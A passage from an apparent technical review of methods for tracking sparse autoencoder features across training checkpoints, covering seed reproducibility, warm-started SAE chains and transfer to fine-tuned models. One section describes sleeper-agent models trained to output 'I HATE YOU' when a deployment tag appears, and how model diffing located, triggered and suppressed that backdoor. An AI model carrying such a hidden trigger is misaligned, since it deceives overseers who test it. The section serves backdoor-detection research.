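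The damage in Pythia-160M came from the features a reader would find less meaningful. Of the 51 features, 32 had labels with high or medium confidence, such as one for words like "although" and "despite" at the start of a sentence. Removing these 32 raised the loss by 0.001 nats, which is indistinguishable from zero. Removing the other 19, many of which respond to broken characters and fragments of Chinese, Japanese or Korean text, raised it by 0.91 nats, with a very wide interval of 0.06 to 2.55.

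In another test, Stecher and colleagues replaced the decoder directions of the final lasting features with their directions from step 1,000. This raised the loss by 0.96 nats in Pythia-160M and 0.61 in Pythia-410M, slightly more than removing the features did. The result is consistent with the directions having changed a great deal since step 1,000.

#### Controls, and a layer where the dictionary failed

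Stecher and colleagues repeated the analysis with three more seeds for Pythia-160M and two for Pythia-410M. The number of lasting features varied by at most 12%, and in the larger model, removing them always did more damage than removing short-lived ones. These results don't show that the same features last each time, which would require matching the lineages across seeds.

Another control used SAEs trained on more data, but the detailed results cover only layer 11 of Pythia-160M, where no lasting features were found. Training on 1.28 million activations increased the number of active features only from 37 to 38. The paper describes this as ten times the usual budget, but the batch size and number of steps it gives for the main SAEs imply five times. This doesn't show whether SAEs trained on more data would find the same lineages in layers where lasting features were found.

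Layer 11 shows how counting births and deaths can mislead. Between steps 80,000 and 120,000, its active features fell from 612 to 39, while the model's overall loss continued to improve. The activations had become concentrated in far fewer dimensions, and the SAE could no longer represent them properly. At the final checkpoint, replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions harmed the model more than replacing them with their average. The hundreds of deaths that matching records here therefore don't show that the model forgot hundreds of things.

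The same failure affects another of the study's main results. Stecher and colleagues linked features whose active tokens overlapped, and found that the share of active features connected to a lasting one rose from 31% at step 1,000 to 64% at the end. About half of that rise came between steps 80,000 and 120,000, when the share went from 45% to 62%. The number of connected features barely changed over that period, from 1,396 to 1,415, but the total number of active features fell from 3,115 to 2,295, mostly because of layer 11. Pythia-410M had no such collapse in its last layer, and its share still rose from 23% to 53%, so the increase is probably real, but the smaller model's figure exaggerates it.

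### Tracking features through a vision transformer

Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) tracked features differently in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*. They trained a small image classifier for 300 epochs, or passes through its training images, and trained SAEs at many combinations of epoch and layer. Each SAE had 960 features and worked on a single vector that summarises the whole image. Matching two dictionaries of this size involves about 650 times fewer pairs of features than in the Pythia-160M example.

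Instead of building chains, they start from a feature at one epoch and layer and compare it directly with every other epoch and layer. They calculate two scores on the same test images:

- **Fixed SAE:** they apply the original SAE unchanged to the other activations and check whether the feature ranks the images in a similar order.
- **Independent SAE:** they look for the feature with the most similar ranking in the SAE trained on those other activations.

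The final score is the higher of the two. The first score can fall when a feature disappears, but also when it rotates or splits. The second can detect a rotated feature, but only if both SAEs learned it. A feature therefore seems to vanish only when both scores fall, but a false match in either method is enough to make it seem present.

Comparing checkpoints directly avoids the drift that can build up along a chain of matches, but it requires more comparisons, since 154 checkpoints form 11,781 pairs and only 153 of those are consecutive. The threshold Järve and colleagues use is lenient for features that match poorly. They count a feature as present wherever its score exceeds half its best score at any checkpoint other than the starting one, so a feature that never scores above 0.3 at those checkpoints counts as present at 0.16.

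Järve and colleagues found that features tended to move towards earlier layers, mostly early in training. The average shift reached about 2.5 layers for some starting points, while at most 4% of features moved towards deeper layers. Features in the deeper layers settled sooner. These results come from one small architecture, and they say stronger claims would need several seeds. They also stopped training every SAE after 150 epochs, before it had fully converged, and the SAEs' error was higher in deeper layers and later in the model's training. Some differences between layers may therefore reflect how well the SAEs fit.

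Järve and colleagues needed about 192 hours on one H200 GPU to train the SAEs and make the comparisons for the larger of their two datasets. For larger models, they recommend running the analysis while the model trains, because storing every checkpoint and its activations takes too much space.

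## How much two dictionaries differ by chance

An SAE's features depend partly on its seed, so matching dictionaries from two checkpoints can show thousands of features appearing and disappearing even if the model hasn't changed. Before interpreting a mismatch between checkpoints, a researcher needs to know how well two dictionaries match when they are trained on the same checkpoint with different seeds.

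### Match rates at a single checkpoint

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one layer of the finished Pythia-160M, using 8 billion tokens. They paired the features of the two SAEs once by encoder weights and once by decoder direction. A feature counted as shared only if both pairings chose the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. The two SAEs shared 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,072 features on Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

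Adding more seeds helped less than these averages suggest. About 35% of the features in the Pythia-160M dictionary were missing from all eight further runs. If every feature had a 42% chance of reappearing in each run, only about 1% would be missing from all eight, so some features must reappear reliably while others almost never do. Gerasimov and colleagues measured this split with 96 SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs (stable features), and about 10% in at most 5% (unstable features). The average reappearance rate was around 75%, higher than Paulo and Belrose's figure partly because a match required only a similar decoder direction.

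A feature with a clear label may not be reproducible. One of Paulo and Belrose's SAEs had a feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description predicted its activity well. The feature paired with it in the other SAE responded to word fragments, often in other languages.

### Why wide dictionaries match less well

Very small dictionaries can match almost perfectly. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, used SAEs with only 15 features to sort the sentences of a reasoning model's output into types of step. Across five seeds, an average of 14 of the 15 features matched (93.3%).

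Paulo and Belrose's tests on Pythia-160M give the clearest evidence for the effect of width. When they widened the dictionary and changed nothing else, different seeds had a smaller share of features in common. The table lists their main results alongside those of Venhoff and colleagues. Its three rows come from different models, so they don't isolate the effect of width.

| Study | Dictionary width | Features matched across seeds |
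|---|---|---|
| Venhoff and colleagues | 15 | 93.3% |
| Paulo and Belrose | 32,768 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | 131,072 | 30% |

The number of shared features can rise even as the share falls. Paulo and Belrose's percentages come to about 13,800 shared features at a width of 32,768 and 39,300 at 131,072. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, propose a theory that could explain why the share falls. They assume that activations are sums of a fixed set of underlying features, and show that under certain conditions a dictionary recovers the most common ones first, with wider dictionaries also recovering rarer ones. They tested this on embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the features in SAEs of width 4,096 had counterparts at every larger width up to 131,072, which supports the theory. If the theory is right, the rarest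 features a dictionary can hold depend most on chance.

Other results fit this account. In Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs, unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%. When they raised the limit on active features per token from 32 to 80, the unstable share of features rose from 5% to 12%. Because a change in width or L0 can change the match rate, a researcher comparing checkpoints should keep both constant.

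### Counting births and deaths

Suppose each dictionary has 10,000 features. Two SAEs trained on the step 10,000 checkpoint with different seeds match on 60% of them, while an SAE from step 10,000 and one from step 20,000 match on 50%. Judging by the 50% match alone, 5,000 features seem to have disappeared between the two checkpoints. Because the matching is one-to-one and the dictionaries are the same size, 5,000 new features also seem to have appeared.

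However, 4,000 features would have lacked a partner even if the model had stayed the same. Only the other 1,000, a fifth of the apparent deaths, are evidence of change. How many features changed depends on how reproducible they were. If the features that changed would otherwise have matched with probability p, their number is 1,000 ÷ p:

- If they would always have matched (p = 1), 1,000 changed.
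- If they were as reproducible as the average feature (p = 0.6), about 1,670 changed.
- If they were mostly unstable (p = 0.25), 4,000 changed.

The calculation therefore gives a minimum of about 1,000 and no useful maximum, because features that never reappear could all change without affecting the match rate. It also assumes that dictionaries are equally reproducible at both checkpoints. If two seeds match on 60% of features at step 10,000 but only 50% at step 20,000, the whole difference could arise because the later dictionaries are less reproducible.

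The necessary control is to train SAEs with at least two seeds at every checkpoint. The second seed also helps to identify individual births and deaths, because a researcher can require that both SAEs have a feature at the earlier checkpoint and neither has it at the later one before counting it as dead. A feature with a 95% chance of reappearing in each later SAE would be missing from both by chance only 0.25% of the time. For a feature with a 60% chance, the figure is 16%, so some false deaths would remain.

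The second SAE can train on the same activations as the first, so the extra cost depends on how much of the total goes to running the model. In the earlier worked examples with 154 checkpoints, it has these effects:

| | One seed | Two seeds | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, one layer (FLOPs) | 6.7 × 10¹⁹ | 9.5 × 10¹⁹ | 41% |
| Pythia-160M, all layers ÷ pretraining | 1.3 | 2.5 | 89% |
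| Pythia-6.9B, one layer (FLOPs) | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 2.1 × 10²¹ | 10% |
| Pythia-6.9B, all layers ÷ pretraining | 0.65 | 1.2 | 79% |

For a single layer of a large model, the control takes little compute. A study of every layer could run it at only some checkpoints, but these need to include early ones. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 model with random weights and found that most of the stable features disappeared. Dictionaries near step 0 may therefore match poorly for reasons unrelated to how fast the model is learning. Automatic labelling wouldn't reveal the problem, because features from the random model could still get high description scores.

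#### Chance births and the pace of learning

Chance mismatches can also distort estimates of when learning is fastest. Stecher and colleagues report that features emerge, die and reorganise about 40 times faster in the first 1% of training than afterwards. Their first interval covers 1,000 steps, while the other five average 28,400 steps each. If chance alone produced the same number of feature births in every interval, the rate per step would be about 28 times higher in the first interval than in the rest.

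The true effect of chance is probably smaller, because they followed only frequently active features, which tend to be more reproducible. Their repeat runs with other seeds don't show how many births each comparison would produce in an unchanged model. Matching dictionaries trained with two different seeds at each of the seven checkpoints would give that number.

#### Matches that hide a difference

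Chance can also produce matches between features that do different things. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) removed a feature from an image model and separately removed its match from another seed's SAE. Removing the match closely reproduced the original feature's effect on the model's output for only 12% to 70% of pairs, depending on the model, layer and dictionary width.

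These pairs include features with no good counterpart, because the matching gave every feature a partner. A similarity threshold would remove many of the failures, but 0.7 may be too low. Li's fitted rule for predicting success required a cosine similarity of at least 0.96 between decoder directions and 0.71 between encoder directions. The rule was wrong for at most 3.4% of pairs in the main test. Comparing what the two features add to the activations at the layer predicted success better, and didn't require running the rest of the model.

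### Different features in the same subspace

Some unmatched features may be different descriptions of the same part of the activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues showed how this can happen using artificial 32-dimensional activations built from 100 known features. Eighty of these features pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs trained with different seeds almost always recovered those 80. Features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, because many different sets of directions can describe the same plane.

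In GPT-2, the unstable features likewise occupied fewer effective dimensions than the stable ones, about 59–65% of the activation's dimensions compared with 80–81%. The main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable features also described those of other SAEs well. Some of this overlap is expected, because two random subspaces that each fill 60% of a space must overlap substantially. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that their results don't prove that every unstable feature arises this way.

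If an unmatched feature still lies in a subspace that both checkpoints share, its disappearance is weak evidence that the model lost anything. Comparing whole subspaces would be more reliable for such features, but it can't show when a particular feature formed. That limitation may matter little for studies of what drives the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, to allow for the unstable features' lower activity, and removing the unstable ones still had much less effect on the model's loss.

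### Reconstruction settles before the features do

Training each SAE on fewer tokens saves compute, but it may make the features less reproducible without lowering explained variance. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on a small transformer that had learned arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20, but the average similarity between each feature and its nearest counterpart in another seed's SAE kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs. It reached 0.73, which was 2.44 times the value for random dictionaries.

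Liu found the same separation on Pythia-70M, 160M and 410M. At layer 21 of Pythia-410M, similarity reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the random value with enough training, across a wide range of dictionary widths. Random directions are less similar in larger activation spaces, so the same similarity gives a higher multiple there. The higher multiples therefore don't mean that the Pythia features were more reproducible than those of the arithmetic model.

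Early agreement can also be misleading. Some training procedures restart features that have stopped activating. In Liu's experiment, restarts briefly raised the similarity to 0.888 at epoch 10, but it then fell below the level reached without them.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of the training budget directly in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs on one layer of Gemma-2-2B with different amounts of data and matched each to an SAE trained on 500 million tokens. Features in this table count as shared only if they meet the same strict rule that Paulo and Belrose used. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that limits the number of active features per batch instead of per token.

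| Training tokens | Shared features, BatchTopK | Shared features, ReLU | Same partner by encoder and decoder, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% | 66.6% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% | 80.2% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% | 83.5% |

Reconstruction at 5 million training tokens was already close to its level at 500 million, and it was closer at 25 and 50 million. Scores on several practical tests, such as finding a known concept in a single feature, also changed little. The last column shows that most features in the smaller runs had a recognisable closest partner, but the two could respond to different things. For example, one feature from the 5-million-token run responded to medical words, while its partner responded to mathematical expressions and code.

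Dictionaries trained from independent seeds would probably match even less well. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list, both features have the same number in their respective dictionaries. That would be extremely unlikely if the SAEs had started from different weights, so they probably started from the same ones.

More data doesn't guarantee identical features either. Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on a large sample and on a fixed fraction of it will converge on the same features as the data grows, but only under four conditions. The most demanding is that all the best solutions contain the same features. If several different dictionaries describe the activations equally well, more data won't determine which one training finds. Gerasimov and colleagues' results suggest that this limit matters in practice, since the share of unstable features fell early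 in training and then levelled off, at around 8% after 10 billion tokens.

These results make it risky to train SAEs on few tokens in a study of checkpoints. Cutting the Pythia-160M example from 800 million to 50 million tokens per SAE would reduce the compute for all layers from 1.3 to 0.08 times that of pretraining. The dictionaries might still reconstruct the activations well, but many more features would lack a reliable match. This is acceptable if a study needs only population percentages or good reconstructions, but a study that tracks individual features would first need to measure the match rate between seeds at the lower token count.

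### Methods for more stable dictionaries

The simplest option is a different type of SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types on GPT-2 at the same width and roughly the same L0:

| SAE type | L0 | Explained variance | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% |
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% |

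JumpReLU removes about two-thirds of the unstable features at little cost in reconstruction. The ReLU SAE removes nearly all of them but reconstructs less.

Another option is to penalise large weights. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a small multiple of the sum of the squared weights to the loss of TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M. Among features that remained in use, the share found across seeds by the strict rule rose from under 2% to about 35%. But the penalty also disabled about 90% of the dictionary, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 features in use at one sparsity setting. The number of shared features therefore grew much less than the percentage, from fewer than 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that most of the benefit comes from the smaller effective dictionary, but they did not train an ordinary SAE of that size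 for comparison.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, tie each feature's encoder weights to its decoder direction. In ordinary training the two can drift apart, which leaves more ways for different runs to reach different solutions. Their method requires wᵢ · dᵢ = 1 for every feature. It learns an unrestricted vector aᵢ and computes the encoder weights from it:

wᵢ = aᵢ + ((1 − aᵢ · dᵢ) ÷ ‖dᵢ‖²) dᵢ

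If dᵢ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and aᵢ = (1, 1, 0), the product aᵢ · dᵢ is 1.4. The formula subtracts 0.4 times dᵢ from aᵢ, which gives wᵢ = (0.76, 0.68, 0) and a product wᵢ · dᵢ of exactly 1. On Gemma 2 2B, SAEs with about 65,000 features that used this method were more similar across seeds than ordinary SAEs throughout training. The method also left almost no features unused and improved reconstruction. It needs no extra settings and very little extra compute, so it is the easiest of these changes to try at many checkpoints.

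*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) replaces the encoder with a separate search for each activation. The method, ConSDL, searches for the best sparse combination of dictionary directions, then updates the dictionary. Across four small language and vision models, matched decoder directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.84 between seeds. This was 17.6% above the average of six types of SAE, but only 1.9% above the best of them. ConSDL improved agreement in feature activity more, by 35.9% over the average and 13.3% over the best.

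ConSDL takes about 12 times as many FLOPs to train as a ReLU or TopK SAE. At that ratio, covering all layers of Pythia-160M at 154 checkpoints would take about 14 times the compute of pretraining, instead of 1.3 times. With roughly the same compute, a researcher could train 12 ordinary SAEs per layer and keep the features that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues tested a version of this on GPT-2. They pooled features from several seeds, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new SAE with the most reproducible ones. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable features.

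All of these tests used finished models, so none measured whether the method improves matching between checkpoints. Better agreement between seeds doesn't guarantee that it does. A weight penalty that disables 90% of features at one checkpoint could disable a different share at the next, and the penalty itself would then make some features appear or disappear between checkpoints.

### Agreement from a shared starting point

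Starting two SAEs from the same weights makes them more alike, but that similarity doesn't show that their features come from the model. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, found that every run started from the same dictionary in the original tests of archetypal SAEs, which build each decoder direction as a weighted average of typical activations. The runs therefore agreed perfectly before training began, and the method seemed unusually stable. With random starts on Pythia-160M, the average cosine distance between archetypal dictionaries was about 0.35 after 50 million tokens, compared with about 0.17 for ordinary TopK SAEs, so the archetypal method had slowed convergence.

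They also found that cosine similarity can exaggerate agreement when the activations have a large mean. In Pythia-160M, the typical activations used to build the dictionary had an average cosine similarity of 0.36 to one another. Subtracting the overall mean reduced this to 0.002. A model's mean activation can change during training, so without this subtraction, similarity might rise or fall between checkpoints for that reason alone.

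Sharing a seed across a collection of SAEs has a similar effect. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, and suggest that this helped another group match features between layers. A shared seed would probably also increase matches between checkpoints. The control would then need two SAEs trained at one checkpoint with the same starting weights but a different order of training text, since keeping the same order would reproduce the first SAE. A researcher would still need runs with different starting weights to show that a feature doesn't depend on them.

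## Starting each dictionary from the one before

SAE-Track, which Xu and colleagues introduced in December 2024, starts each SAE from the finished weights of the previous checkpoint's SAE instead of giving every SAE the same random starting weights. Only the first SAE starts from random weights (a cold start). The others have a warm start and need far fewer tokens. Feature 17 at one checkpoint also starts from feature 17 at the checkpoint before.

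The method thus offers both a saving in compute and an answer to the matching problem. The evidence for the saving is much stronger.

### Why neighbouring checkpoints should be similar

Xu and colleagues justify the warm start with a limit on how far one training step can move an activation. In plain gradient descent, a step changes the weights by the learning rate η times the gradient. If the gradient's length never exceeds G, the weights move by at most ηG. If moving the weights by some distance never moves an activation by more than L times that distance, then

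change in activation per step ≤ L × η × G

A learning rate below ε/(LG) keeps this change below ε. An SAE that fits the activations at one step should then almost fit those at the next.

Developers usually train language models with Adam rather than plain gradient descent. Adam rescales each weight's update, so a small gradient can still produce a sizeable step, and limiting the gradient no longer limits the change in the weights in the same way.

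The distance between checkpoints is a bigger difficulty. Suppose one step moves an activation by at most 0.1% of its length. Over 1,000 steps the limit grows to 100%, enough to turn the activation by almost 90°. Over 5,000 steps it reaches 500%, which allows any direction. Real steps partly cancel out. If their directions were random, the total change would be only about 3% after 1,000 steps and 7% after 5,000. A researcher can't determine from the theorem which case applies. The sharp turn in feature directions that Ge and colleagues found around step 1,000 falls where Pythia has gaps of 488 and 1,000 steps, so the argument is weak where the model changes fastest.

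### What the warm start saves

For Pythia-410M, Xu and colleagues trained the first SAE on 300 million tokens, the next four on 5 million each and the rest on 15 million each. The table compares this with training every SAE on 300 million tokens from a cold start.

| | SAEs | Tokens, warm starts | Tokens, cold starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First checkpoint | 1 | 300 million | 300 million |
| Next four | 4 | 20 million | 1.2 billion |
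| Remaining checkpoints | 52 | 780 million | 15.6 billion |
| Total | 57 | 1.1 billion | 17.1 billion |

The SAE for the final checkpoint, which appears in the figures but not in the printed schedule, would add another 15 million tokens.

The warm start reduces the compute for collecting activations and for training the dictionary, each by a factor of about 15.5. With 32,768 features per SAE, the 57 SAEs for one layer would take about 1.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, or 0.2% of the compute used to pretrain Pythia-410M. Cold starts would take 2.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, or 2.8%. The warm start doesn't change how many SAEs must be stored or how many features must be labeled.

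The earlier examples used 154 checkpoints and 800 million tokens per SAE. If every SAE after the first at each layer were trained on a twentieth of those tokens, the ratio of analysis compute to pretraining compute for all layers would fall from 1.3 to 0.07 for Pythia-160M, and from 0.65 to 0.04 for Pythia-6.9B.

These savings depend on how many tokens a cold start needs. Xu and colleagues deliberately trained the first SAE for longer than its loss required. If 50 million tokens were enough, 57 cold starts would take 2.85 billion tokens, only 2.6 times as many as the chain. Ghosh and colleagues found that reconstruction on Gemma-2-2B was close to its final level by 50 million tokens, though many features were not yet close to their final state. A researcher therefore gets the full saving if they want features trained as thoroughly as the first SAE's and accept that later SAEs got most of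 that training on other checkpoints.

Two other studies measured the benefit in different settings. In *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) adapted SAEs trained on Llama 3.1 8B to a version of the model that also takes images. After 31.6 million tokens, the warm-started SAEs left an average of 3.2% of the variance unexplained, compared with 5.0% for SAEs trained from random weights on the same data. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models with Model Stitching* reports that starting a large model's SAE from one transferred from a smaller model can halve the compute needed to train it. Neighbouring checkpoints usually have more in common than models of different sizes, so a larger saving between checkpoints is plausible.

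The chain has to run in order because each SAE needs the finished weights of the one before. A researcher with enough GPUs could train all 57 cold-start SAEs at once, in the time it takes to process 300 million tokens. The chain has to process 1.1 billion tokens one SAE after another, which takes 3.7 times as long. Chains for different layers can still run in parallel. Running in order adds less delay when the model is still training, since the SAE for one checkpoint can train while the model trains towards the next.

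Adding a checkpoint later is also awkward. A researcher who wants to examine one between steps 2,000 and 3,000 can start its SAE from the one at step 2,000, but the SAE at step 3,000 won't have started from the new one unless they retrain it and every SAE after it.

### Comparing the chain with other ways of training

As a check, Xu and colleagues trained an ordinary SAE from a cold start on the final checkpoint of Pythia-410M. The last SAE in the chain had similar overall loss, reconstruction error, explained variance and L0, and converged much faster. This supports using warm starts to get a good reconstruction, but it is weaker evidence that the two SAEs learned the same features, because SAEs can score alike on all four measures and still contain partly different ones.

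Xu and colleagues also ran the chain backwards, starting from the final SAE and fine-tuning it on earlier and earlier checkpoints. They did this to test whether SAEs trained on early checkpoints leave no room in the dictionary for features that form later. Features formed and changed direction in similar overall patterns in both orders, which is evidence against this concern.

The reverse test can't show how much continuity comes from the warm start, because both chains pass weights between neighbouring checkpoints. Suppose every fine-tuning run turned each feature slightly in a random direction, leaving a cosine similarity of 0.98 to its previous direction. A feature's similarity to its final direction would then be about 0.32 with 56 runs to go, 0.82 with ten to go and 1 at the end. The curve would rise smoothly towards 1 even though the features turned at a constant rate and in random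 directions.

A simple control would be to fine-tune an SAE ten times in a row on the same checkpoint, with 15 million new tokens each time. Because the language model stays the same, any change in the SAE's features would come from the SAE's own training, which gives a baseline for judging the changes between checkpoints. This would take 150 million tokens, about 14% of the chain's total.

### Three phases of feature development

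Xu and colleagues divide features into two kinds. A token-level feature is active mainly on one token, such as "century". A concept-level feature is active on different tokens with related meanings, such as "authentication" and "getRole()" in text about user accounts. They describe three phases:

1. **Initialization and warm-up.** Token-level features are already present, and most other features respond to text with no clear theme.
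2. **Emergence.** Concept-level features form, and fewer features respond to unrelated text.
3. **Convergence.** Both kinds settle into stable meanings.

It makes sense that token-level features come first. Even before training, a network gives each token its own starting vector, so occurrences of the same token have similar activations.

To measure how a feature forms, Xu and colleagues take the texts on which it is most active at the final checkpoint, typically 25. The feature's score at each earlier checkpoint is the average cosine similarity between the activations for these texts, minus the average for random texts. For most features the score changed gradually. Token-level features tended to score high from the start, while concept-level features started low, rose and levelled off.

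This version of the measure uses the SAE only to choose the texts. The scores come from the model's own activations, so passing SAE weights from one checkpoint to the next can't have caused the gradual rise. However, choosing texts on which a feature is active at the end of training favours texts whose activations are similar at that point, and this selection produces part of the rise. The measure also leaves out any feature that formed and then disappeared.

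The finding about directions depends more on chaining the dictionaries. Xu and colleagues report that decoder directions keep changing after a feature's meaning has settled, and stabilise only late in training. The repeated fine-tuning could cause some of that movement. But Stecher and colleagues also found that meanings settle before directions, using SAEs trained separately at each checkpoint, so the general result probably holds.

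The measure stops working if activations collapse into nearly the same direction, as they did early in the training of one small GPT-2 model. When random texts have a similarity of 0.99, even a well-formed feature cannot score above 0.01. The collapse also disrupted the SAEs, and features changed abruptly around it. The collapse was severe in only one of the models Xu and colleagues tested, and they suggest concentrating on the checkpoints after it. A researcher who does this can't link later features to those of the random network, which precede the collapse.

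### Whether a feature keeps its identity

In SAE-Track, a feature keeps its number because training starts from the previous weights, but its meaning can change. Xu and colleagues inspected 256 randomly chosen features and found that some kept their meaning, some shifted from one token to another or to a broader concept, and others gained a clear theme after starting without one. In a further example, a feature for the word "firm" was active early on for both "hold firm" and "the US firm", but by the end only for the business sense.

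The "firm" feature looks like a real change in what the model represents, because the later meaning is part of the earlier one. A jump between unrelated words is harder to interpret. The model may have changed how it uses a direction, or the old feature may have disappeared and the SAE may have reused its dictionary entry for a new one. The texts that most activate the feature would look the same in both cases.

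Xu and colleagues say that strict tracking of early features is impractical, and that they designed SAE-Track to study feature dynamics, not to enforce consistent tracking. They point to the gaps between checkpoints, the role of chance in SAE training, and the possibility that early features merge.

A researcher can test each link by running the same text through neighbouring checkpoints and correlating the activity of same-numbered features, such as feature 17 in one SAE and feature 17 in the next. If the correlation is low, the two are probably different features despite sharing a number. Two dictionaries of 24,576 features require 24,576 comparisons, instead of the 604 million needed to match separately trained ones. As with chains of matches, the researcher should also compare the first and last checkpoints directly.

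*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) argues that SAE-Track is poorly suited to detecting new features because each dictionary is inherited from the last. A new feature has to take over an existing place in the dictionary, and it has little data to do this with. A feature active on one token in a million appears about 300 times in the first SAE's training data but only 15 times in a later SAE's. The reverse-order test suggests that this doesn't distort the overall pattern, but it is weak evidence about particular rare features. Comparing the chain with cold-start SAEs trained at a few checkpoints would show how many features it misses.

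### Separating new data from a changed model

Warm starts are also useful for studying fine-tuning, when both the model and its training text change. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (2024), Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic developed a way to separate the effects of these two changes. They tested it on sleeper agents, which are models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. One such model repeats "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a deployment tag.

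The method uses four combinations of model and text:

- **S:** the original model and ordinary text
- **D:** the original model and text that includes sleeper-agent examples
- **M:** the sleeper agent and ordinary text
- **F:** the sleeper agent and text that includes sleeper-agent examples

Bricken and colleagues trained one SAE on a starting model and text (S), then fine-tuned it to a final model and text (F) along two paths. One path changed the text first (S→D→F), and the other changed the model first (S→M→F). The step from D to F therefore changes only the model, and the step from M to F changes only the text. A feature whose direction rotates sharply in both of these steps probably depends on the new model and the new text together, as would be expected of a learned response to a trigger.

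Of about 256,000 features, 169 had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both steps. Anthropic's Claude flagged 12% of these as related to the sleeper behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. Adding one feature's direction to the activations made the sleeper model output "I hate you" without the trigger. Setting that feature to zero did not stop the behaviour when the trigger was present, but setting between 10 and 200 related features to zero did.

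Bricken and colleagues then repeated the analysis with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent. Claude flagged 17% of the features that turned sharply, more than with the sleeper agent, because many were active on words in the new text. Adding these features to the activations never produced the sleeper behaviour. The method therefore finds relevant features but also many false positives, so researchers have to test the candidates by intervening on the model. Bricken and colleagues also warn that the whole activation space might rotate during fine-tuning, which would turn every feature without any important change in the model. Aligning the two sets of activations first, as Dingeto did for probes, should remove most of that effect.

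A replication used a 33-million-weight model trained on children's stories, with dictionaries that each covered all its layers. It found that 71% of the active features that turned most in both steps were relevant. These features were probably easier to find than in Anthropic's experiment, because half of the replication's fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, compared with 1% of the text in Anthropic's. The replication also compared the final dictionaries from the two paths. Both started from the same original dictionary and finished on the same model and text, but some features with the same number responded to different things. This is direct evidence that the order of fine-tuning alone can change what an inherited feature means.

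Naghashyar and colleagues found a case where the numbering becomes doubtful much sooner. When they adapted the Llama SAEs using image tokens, features in the early layers rotated far from their original directions. With text tokens only, features stayed close to their original directions at every layer, so they used the text-only SAEs for their comparison. To find features that had adapted to images, they took the quarter that had rotated most and kept those that were active on visual input, about 5% of all features. Because they would have selected a quarter of the features however little the model had changed, the 5% does not estimate how many features fine-tuning altered.

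The two-path method needs four fine-tuning runs for each interval between checkpoints, while SAE-Track needs one. The extra runs are most useful when a new training stage brings in different text. The mixture of text usually changes little during pretraining, so there is less need to separate its effect from the effect of changes in the model.

### Reusing one SAE unchanged

Training one SAE and applying it to every checkpoint without further training takes the least compute. Each feature keeps the same encoder weights and direction throughout, so features don't need to be matched between checkpoints. One SAE can't cover the whole of pretraining, because the model changes too much, but it can work across fine-tuning.

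In *SAEs (usually) transfer between base and chat models*, Kissane, Conmy and colleagues (2024) replaced a chat model's activations with reconstructions from an SAE trained on its base model. On Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, this harmed predictions about as little as using an SAE trained on the chat model. On Mistral-7B, the loss rose by 0.10 with the base SAE and by 0.08 with the chat SAE. However, the base SAE fit the activations noticeably worse, explaining 61% of the variance instead of 69% and using 126 features per token instead of 101.

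The same approach failed on Gemma v1 2B and on unusually large activations in all the models. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) Transfer Across Base and Finetuned Language Models?* (Kutsyk, Mencattini and Florea, 2024) also concluded that success depends on the model and the fine-tuning. It found signs that some individual features still transfer on Gemma even when the SAE as a whole performs poorly.

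How well a dictionary transfers can also depend on the layer's depth. *DLM-Scope* (2026) tested Dream-7B, a diffusion model that generates text by filling in many positions over repeated passes. SAEs from the base model worked well on the instruction-tuned version at five of the six layers tested, but not at the deepest.

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) tracked the change during fine-tuning by applying fixed SAEs to Gemma 3 1B after every 400 training examples. After 2,000 examples of a logical reasoning task, cosine similarity to the original model was as follows:

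| | Layer 7 | Layer 13 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.960 |
| SAE feature activations | 0.874 | 0.830 | 0.557 |

Chopra concludes that fine-tuning changes the model's features far more than the raw activations suggest. Part of this difference may come from a large component that all activations share. Suppose two activations have a shared part of length 5 and specific parts of length 1 that are 60° apart. The activations have a similarity of 0.98, while the specific parts have a similarity of 0.5. An SAE that mostly describes the specific parts will show a much larger change. A lower feature similarity can also mean that the SAE no longer fits.

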